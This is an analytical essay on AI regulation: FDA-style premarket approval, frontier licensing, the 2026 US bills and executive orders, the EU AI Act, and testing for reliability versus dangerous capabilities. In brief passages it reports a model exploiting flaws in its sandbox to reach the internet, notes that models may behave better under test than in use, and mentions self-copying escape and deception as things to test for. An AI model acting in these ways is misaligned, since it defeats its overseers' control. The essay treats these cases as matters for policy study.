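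Another difficulty is that many manufacturers build on someone else's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how a device can change when the developer updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering responses that range from record-keeping to approval before each change takes effect. A manufacturer might also have the FDA approve a plan of likely changes in advance, so that it need not seek approval for each one.

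Developers might also give the FDA confidential information about their models for staff to consult when reviewing a device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective. The FDA has a similar arrangement for companies that supply ingredients to drug makers, and the AI Now Institute suggested in 2024 that this arrangement might offer lessons for AI.

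None of this would cover a general chatbot whose developer does not offer it as a medical product, even if nurses use it to decide which patients to see first.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a new agency in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He compared complex algorithms to drugs because experts may be unable to tell what either will do by inspecting it. The agency would set standards and require disclosure, but only the most dangerous and opaque algorithms would need approval before sale. Stuart Russell, a catastrophic-risk advocate, co-wrote a similar proposal with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. They wanted scrutiny to vary, just as the FDA is stricter with drugs than with nutritional supplements.

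Gary Marcus proposed premarket approval for AI to the U.S. Senate in May 2023. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted companies to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outsiders to judge that case. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that outside programmers had built within weeks of an OpenAI release and that could use the internet and read source code. Marcus thought someone outside the company should check such a product for security risks before its release.

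In written answers the following month, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) compared large releases of AI to new medicines and suggested something like clinical trials for them. Outside experts could ask for more data or more safeguards. Small releases for research might need only registration. Coverage under Marcus's rule would therefore depend on how many people a product will reach (at the hearing he spoke of products that go to 100 million people), whereas under most of the laws in the last section it depends on training compute or purpose. His rule would cover a popular chatbot but might miss a triage tool that a few hospitals use.

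Two proposals later in 2023 put more weight on the burden of proof. "Safe before Sale", written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, applied the FDA comparison to foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. It proposed that regulators check these models at several points during development and use. "Zero Trust AI Governance", by AI Now and two other advocacy groups, argued that governments should not rely on companies' assurances. It called for enforcement of existing laws, simple prohibitions, and a requirement that companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. By 2026 the White House had also used the FDA comparison.

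The AI Now Institute's 2024 report is more cautious than the campaign the institute had joined a year earlier. It grew out of a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others, many of whom decided that the US did not need an FDA for AI, "at least not in that exact form". The institute does not say whether there should be a new agency. It draws lessons from the FDA and criticises much about it, including its dependence on fees from the companies it regulates.

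The AI Now Institute's main lesson from drug regulation is that premarket approval produces information. Before the FDA existed, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked, or to tell anyone. Approval gave them a reason, and the evidence they produced also helped doctors and other researchers. AI companies, by contrast, have favoured red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company chooses the tests, which look for faults but don't measure whether the product is useful. The AI Now Institute also wants evidence of benefit, which fits Raji and colleagues' complaint that officials assume AI products work.

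A government could demand much of this information without the power to block a product, and the institute says that documentation alone would be a great improvement. But a large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and would find it much harder to ignore a regulator that could keep its product off the market.

### Why a general-purpose model is a poor match for a drug

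Every bottle of an approved drug contains the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell think approval depends on this more than people realise, because the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only if they all took the same thing. It is hard to say what the product is with a frontier model, because developers update it, customers fine-tune it, and other programmers connect it to tools that let it act in new ways. Any of these changes could make it more dangerous, and a regulator would have to decide which ones create a new product that needs a new approval.

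The FDA's reviewers also know most of what might go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed ways to detect liver damage and estimate how often a drug causes it. People can name some harms from frontier models but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Red-teaming does not solve this, because testers can only try the attacks and accidents they imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

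A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, but an AI model can hurt people who have never used it, as in the hypothetical blackout. A model can also cause harm before it goes on sale, either during the developer's own tests or because someone steals a copy, whereas few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent this harm, so a regulator might have to approve large training runs or the data centres where they take place. A country would still be exposed to models built in other countries.

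Enforcement is also easier for drugs because doctors, pharmacists and insurers help keep unapproved medicines out of use. AI has nothing comparable yet. In 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 people to examine banks, another heavily supervised industry. However, large training runs for frontier AI need so much computing power that cloud companies may be able to notice them, which would make enforcement easier.

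Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for frontier models. They point out that the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale about three decades before it could veto new ones, and that its methods improved along with statistics and pharmacology. AI regulators might likewise begin with registration and incident reports and add a veto once they know what to test for. Countries will not necessarily compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulators became stricter and moved closer to the American model.

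Supporters of this gradual approach acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen while regulators are still learning. Catastrophic-risk advocates want a veto mainly to prevent a first disaster that may be too large to learn from. The history of the FDA is not encouraging for that purpose, because the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed disasters.

### Approving one use at a time

Most of these difficulties shrink if the regulator approves a product for one use. The AI Now Institute also thinks that the FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications. The maker of the triage model from the last section, for example, can submit a fixed version for a stated purpose. Doctors already know that the worst likely outcome is a very ill patient waiting too long. Anyone who steals the model gets only a program that ranks patients.

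The risk is also measurable. If a tool misses a proportion *p* of critically ill patients, and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none out of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So to be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than one in 1,000, a hospital would need to see it handle about 3,000 critically ill patients without a miss. Drug companies run trials this large. The formula is no use against an attacker, who does not pick requests at random, so 3,000 harmless answers are little evidence that the safeguards will withstand a request carefully worded to get round them.

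Some problems remain even for triage. If the tool runs on another company's language model, an update to that model may change the tool's rankings after the trial. Epic's newer sepsis model needed different alarm settings at different hospitals, so national approval would not replace local checks. The AI Now Institute adds that the hospital chooses the tool while the patient bears the consequences, often without knowing the software exists.

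Approval by use also misses uses that a developer does not declare. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules that depend on how people use AI. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Drug regulation has a similar problem, because doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes that are not on its label. But doctors are trained and can lose their licences, whereas people can use a chatbot without going through any such professional.

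Approval for single uses looks workable for high-stakes products and would address much of what worries reliability critics, but it would do very little about the blackout.

### Delay, large firms and free speech

Critics of the FDA often say it is too slow. Officials who approve a harmful drug are blamed for it, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know it would have saved them. Premarket review of AI could cause the same problem. If the early warnings from Epic's newer sepsis model save lives, delaying it for a year of review would have led to more deaths. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for technological stagnation.

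Since 1987 the FDA has created several expedited routes to approve especially promising drugs faster, and by 2019 about 60% of new drugs used at least one. The AI Now Institute reports limited evidence that these routes bring patients much extra benefit, and some concern that they make drugs less safe. It is also hard to save time without giving up evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, so hiring more reviewers would help only a little.

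Sam Altman told the senators that companies should release AI systems while they are still fairly weak, because society needs time to find their limits and adapt. This is reasonable, but it supports small early releases more than a launch to everyone at once. Marcus's light rules for small releases would allow them, and drug trials expose people in stages for much the same reason. For something like triage, the alternative to a trial before sale is often an uncontrolled experiment on patients afterwards. Altman's argument is much stronger against a rule that would make all new software wait for approval.

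Even sympathetic writers share the worry that approval would favour large firms. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulation can hinder competition. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work only in an industry with a limited number of firms, because the regulator has to know who they are and what they are testing. If so, concentration may be hard to avoid under any approval system. A regulator can reduce the burden by setting lighter requirements for low-risk products, but a trial with 3,000 critically ill patients would still be a serious expense for a small company like the maker of our triage model.

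Large firms may also gain influence over the regulator. By one 2022 estimate, company fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use them. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing that he would step down as head of the FDA. An AI regulator might have another conflict of interest, because it would probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to test their products. Congress could fund the AI regulator from taxes instead of fees, but that would not address officials' moves to industry or the reliance on rented computing power. Marcus, who also worries about regulatory capture, said in Seattle in 2024 that independent scientists should take part in oversight, GeekWire reported.

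The constitutional objection is specific to the United States, where courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires people to get government permission before they speak. A chatbot produces text, and a developer who decides what it will refuse to say is doing something like editing. The AI Now Institute warned in 2024 that courts might treat some AI regulation as a restriction on speech, and that a broad enough ruling could even prevent the government from requiring disclosures. It suggests that a law could regulate the sale of a product rather than its marketing, since advertising is also speech. It also describes an argument that courts should be lenient toward laws that require only factual and uncontroversial information.

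These replies seem good enough for a triage tool. The FDA has reviewed diagnostic software for years, and an urgency score is more like an instrument reading than an opinion. The replies are less convincing for a general chatbot, where a regulator might have to decide which answers are too harmful to allow. Congress would also have to define the regulator's powers clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws, so a company challenging a decision would have a better chance of overturning it.

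### The EU's conformity assessment

The closest existing law is the part of the EU's AI Act that covers high-risk uses. Besides the duties on risk, documentation, accuracy and oversight described earlier, a provider must check the quality of its data and design the system to be secure and keep logs. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to confirm that it meets these requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

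For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside organisation checks some biometric systems, as well as products such as many medical devices that need an outside check under other EU laws. A company can therefore start selling software for sorting job applications without anyone's approval, though national authorities can later ask for its documents and order it to fix or withdraw the product. Carpenter and Ezell mention the Act as a way to regulate market entry that stops short of approval regulation. Without a regulator's veto, a company has less reason to test its product more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

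The Act also requires a new assessment when an update changes a system substantially, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's idea of approving a plan for changes in advance.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. The European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU can buy a hiring tool that has not been through a conformity assessment, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply to it.

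## Licensing developers and blocking model releases

A frontier licence is government permission to train, release or operate a frontier model. Like premarket approval, it requires an official's consent. But the FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks for a stated use, whereas a frontier licence would cover a developer or a model regardless of how customers used it. The official would mainly assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the developer would not have to show that the model does any particular job well. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice might therefore get a licence more easily than one that knows a great deal about viruses.

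### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke AI developers' licences. The agency would write safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

That July, Anderljung and colleagues described licences that might cover only a model's release, or its training as well. Licensing training is more intrusive, but a licence for release alone, like approval before sale, comes too late to prevent thefts and accidents during testing.

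In September 2023 two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Because it covered risky uses, the framework was closer to the reliability critics' position than Altman's proposal was. In autumn 2025 the senators introduced a narrower bill, which would cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill still listed serious damage to civil liberties and competition among the dangers, alongside loss of control and weaponisation.

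### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's first objection to licensing is that a criminal or a hostile state will train a model without applying for a licence. Governments could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but this works only while dangerous models need that much. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology in 2023 that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost $1 million in about eight years. Governments would have to watch increasingly small data centres in more and more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that licensing only the largest models would work for a few years at most.

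One of their examples, Falcon, is weaker evidence than the trend. It was among the best open models of the time and took 384 chips and two months to train, at a cost they put below $1 million. At the chips' rated speed, that is no more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A licensing requirement for frontier models would not have covered Falcon, so its low cost does not show that anyone could cheaply avoid one. But if Epoch AI is right that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year, "a few years" probably overstated how long licensing would work.

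Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of products run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens CVs with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be unable to find work anywhere. The licensed companies would also decide what most chatbots are allowed to say, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. This is a reliability critic's argument, because licensing would increase people's dependence on a few models without making those models work better.

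Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats licensing as a form of nonproliferation, which it contrasts with resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities. It also includes export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments might build it by setting up early warning systems, restricting access to dangerous biological materials, protecting whistleblowers and helping software companies use AI to find flaws in their own code. These defences work against an attacker with a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all. Nonproliferation can fail suddenly if someone leaks a model or discovers a cheaper way to train one.

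Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A catastrophic-risk advocate can reply that leaving developers alone is not neutral, because the public has not agreed to run the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging competition and open releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

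In May 2026 they returned to the subject in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this time answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable capabilities justify extraordinary government action. They propose three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials anticipate, rather than harms that have happened.
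- It burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can count without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rank voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale and say it could help defenders prepare if officials do it well. They call export controls on chips a modest step. Licences that let a government decide which models companies may release rank much higher.

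Their main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Keeping those from spreading has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

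Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically difficult because it requires Congress to find money and many agencies to cooperate, and the federal government is not good at either. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a company. They conclude that the US should get better at ordinary policymaking, but a power grid stays vulnerable until its owner pays for better defences, even if resilience is the right policy.

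### How much a delay is worth

Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment give a version of the catastrophic-risk reply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that companies with early access warned it could endanger critical infrastructure. Anthropic first gave private access to some maintainers of important software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and fix flaws before anyone could exploit them. Such defenders may have needed only a few weeks.

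The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need and how soon attackers get a similar model anyway. Suppose an equally capable model becomes freely available *g* months after the first one, and defenders need *p* months to prepare. If the first developer releases its model at once, defenders are exposed for *p* months. If it gives the model only to defenders, they are exposed for *p* − *g* months, or not at all if *g* is larger. With a gap of six months, a browser maker that needs one month is never exposed, but if a vaccine takes two years, people are still exposed for 18 months. An electricity utility that replaces its control systems over many years is closer to the vaccine case.

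Leicht and Phillips-Robins draw a similar conclusion about biology. They argue that a government that relied only on approving models would have to hold them back for a very long time, so it should start screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment before the dangerous models arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan want much the same measures, and agree that restricting access may help in the short run. The remaining dispute is whether a few months' delay is worth giving officials a power they may misuse or keep extending.

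Catastrophic-risk advocates can also answer the objection that criminals will not apply for licences by pointing to loss of control, which can start inside a large company that would apply for a licence and obey its terms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes such a case, which OpenAI reported in July 2026. An unreleased model was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but its environment had no access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in that environment, then posted the result. OpenAI paused use of the model while it developed new safeguards. A law that covered training and internal use could have required such safeguards beforehand.

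### What Washington did in 2026

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration had let companies test and release models as they liked. A few weeks after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that the government might review models as the FDA reviews drugs. Officials then drafted a much milder order. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the leaked text gave the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed. One clause ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations. Görgen points out that this is a poor match for the FDA, a civilian agency with public rules, whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

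On 21 May Trump withdrew the order shortly before he was due to sign it, saying it "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had each spoken to him in the preceding hours.

Trump signed a new version of the order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It asks developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily so that the government can assess their "advanced cyber capabilities" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). Agencies get up to 30 days instead of 90 (CNA, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*). Kapoor and Narayanan had ranked this kind of order low on their scale when it was still a rumour.

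Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable 5, a version Anthropic had released to the public. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that the controls cut off all access to both models. The department lifted them on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in its models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners before releasing it publicly in July. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the public release, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI agreed to the limits to avoid Anthropic's fate. Because the government had already frozen Anthropic's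 products, it is hard to tell whether any such agreement by OpenAI was voluntary.

Rinehart, who opposes heavy regulation, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". The export controls seem to have all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks, since officials acted on harm they feared, restricted the maker of the tool, and did so without new legislation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who think some government review is necessary, also object to the process because its standards are unknown, its legal authority is disputed, and a company's relations with officials may matter as much as its safety. The events of June 2026 support Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that governments will keep extending such controls. But they also suggest that officials who are alarmed enough will improvise if there is no law, and a law could at least limit what they do.

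The White House finalised a framework for the voluntary tests in August. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders could not tell what the government was testing for or how strictly.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed replacing this improvisation with a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

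The AI industry would likewise fund the new body, but independent members would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. It would use scores on capability benchmarks, which it would update regularly, rather than training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. The same rules would cover foreign and open-weight models. Axios adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US, so each release would in effect need a licence.

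In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Gary Marcus calls the FINRA model excellent. He thinks the White House's testing lacks transparency, independence and breadth, and isn't mandatory. He particularly likes the role Hassabis gives to independent experts, because companies and the government both have conflicts of interest. The government, for example, has considered buying stakes in AI companies.

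Marcus and Hassabis may still want different tests. Marcus asked in 2023 for evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. The body Hassabis proposes would look for a few dangerous capabilities, so a chatbot that invents drug doses could pass. Marcus's complaint about breadth could also apply to Hassabis's plan, unless the body later tested whether products work.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. In the year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Kahn also cites a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Yoshua Bengio accepts that a voluntary start may be practical, but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Sacks, who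 usually opposes regulation, preferred Hassabis's idea to direct regulation by the government. The plan would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army and never sold in the US.

### Who could block a model under the current bills

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three sponsors from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold without going back to Congress but could not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models dangerous.

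The bill would license auditors instead of developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would check that the developer reduces risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Unlike the FDA, the auditor would weigh the model's benefits in general against only its catastrophic risks. An auditor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

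The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that there is an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
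3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts. If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the risk, the finding must include an assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give the power to the department that froze Anthropic's models in June, but with deadlines, written reasons and a judge. It would keep the first two of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks but lack the third.

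An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so the developer and anyone working with it could not evade the order by distilling the model. But it could not recall copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act under the bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but the government might have little evidence to present in the first hours of an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the government act first and defend itself afterwards. Axios had earlier reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency like the one that regulates aviation, with its own power to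 block unsafe models, but his company's draft leaves the final decision to a court.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third bill but have not published a text. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could block the release of some unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall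 out in Senate* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate committee in charge, wants independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Any bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were sufficient. Cruz still hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. If Congress does not pass the House bill by early January, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

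Suppose one of these laws is in force and a popular frontier chatbot gives thousands of people wrong drug doses. Over a year, 200 of them die, in different places and on different days.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Could it stop the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards | A preliminary determination for the first 45 days, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | No |
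| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | No |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Still under negotiation; perhaps the company's proof of precautions and auditors' tests | Probably not |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The deaths in this example are separate incidents, so they would not be added together. The model must also help with a weapon, evade control, or do something without real human oversight that would be a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Wrong advice is none of these. If the chatbot ordered the drugs itself, that would probably not qualify either,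 because a person who did the same by mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold and a shorter list of causes. It is less clear whether the Senate draft would cover the example, because Reuters describes a duty to prevent "harm" and could not find out which precautions would count as reasonable. If the final text says only "harm", a court might apply it to medical advice, but the senators have been talking about catastrophes.

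The bills' sponsors would see this as a reason to pass other laws, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. But a legislator who voted for one of these bills because chatbots give dangerous advice would be mistaken.

The AI Kill Switch Act could cover the chatbot, because it selects systems by training cost and earnings, and a popular product could meet both thresholds regardless of the quality of its medical advice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions mandatory kill switches among the ideas with some support in both parties. But a requirement to build a switch does not establish who may use it or for what reason. Turning off the whole chatbot would also be a crude response to incorrect dosage advice, because it would stop every other use.

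Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies. The National Law Review compares this kind of charter to a bank's. A national bank cannot open without a charter from a federal regulator, which can examine its books, order it to change its practices and ultimately close it. This is close to what Altman asked for in 2023, because the company is what needs permission. But bank examiners check how a bank treats its customers as well as whether it might collapse. If an AI charter included a condition on how the company treats its customers, a regulator could order the company to stop its chatbot from recommending doses and leave the rest running. If the charter dealt only with catastrophic risks, the regulator would have no more power over the chatbot than under the FRONTIER Act.

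## What must be tested: performance in a domain or dangerous capabilities

Reliability critics prefer domain validation, which tests whether a system can fail in normal use. The sponsors of the catastrophic-risk bills in Congress are thinking of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful when someone pushes it to. Partly for that reason, the bills would do nothing about a chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong drug doses.

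So the two kinds of test need different set-ups. A hospital should test the exact version it will buy, with the safeguards on and busy nurses using it. Someone testing whether a model can help with weapons should turn the safeguards off, give the model useful tools and have an expert operate it, because a determined attacker might be able to do all of this.

### One success rate, two meanings

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. In five attempts:

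- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%
- the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵ = 33%

A hospital that needs five correct answers in a row will fail to get them two times out of three, but an attacker who needs only one working attempt is almost certain to get it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes figures that show the same gap. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. On METR's original task set, that length was 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes, about a tenth as long, at 80%. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but an 80% success rate is still far too low for most medical uses.

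Attempts are often not independent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, including Arvind Narayanan, propose a way to measure this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all the tasks.

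An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two scores 1 for consistency, the maximum. An agent that completes each task in four out of five runs scores 0.36. Both succeed 80% of the time on average. The first agent's owner can learn which two tasks not to give it, but the second agent's owner can't predict when it will fail. An attacker would prefer the second agent, because repeated attempts will eventually complete any of the tasks.

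### Testing a system where people use it

The study that made Epic's first sepsis model notorious is a fairly simple example of domain validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. It used a common measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic reported a figure between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the researchers found 0.63. The model also caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, the patients for whom an alarm would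 be most useful.

Epic had not necessarily made a mistake in its analysis. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, a method he considered imprecise. So a regulator who requires a test must also define a correct answer. Results also depend on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model's scores in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

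Wong and colleagues' 2026 study compared Epic's second version directly with the first. It used data collected after four health systems had switched to the new version, while the old one kept running in the background on the same patients without alerting anyone. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Each health system had adjusted the new version to its own past patients before switching it on, so a hospital that skips this step might get worse results.

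To find out whether such an alarm saves lives, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors had it with patients whose doctors did not, ideally forming the two groups at random.

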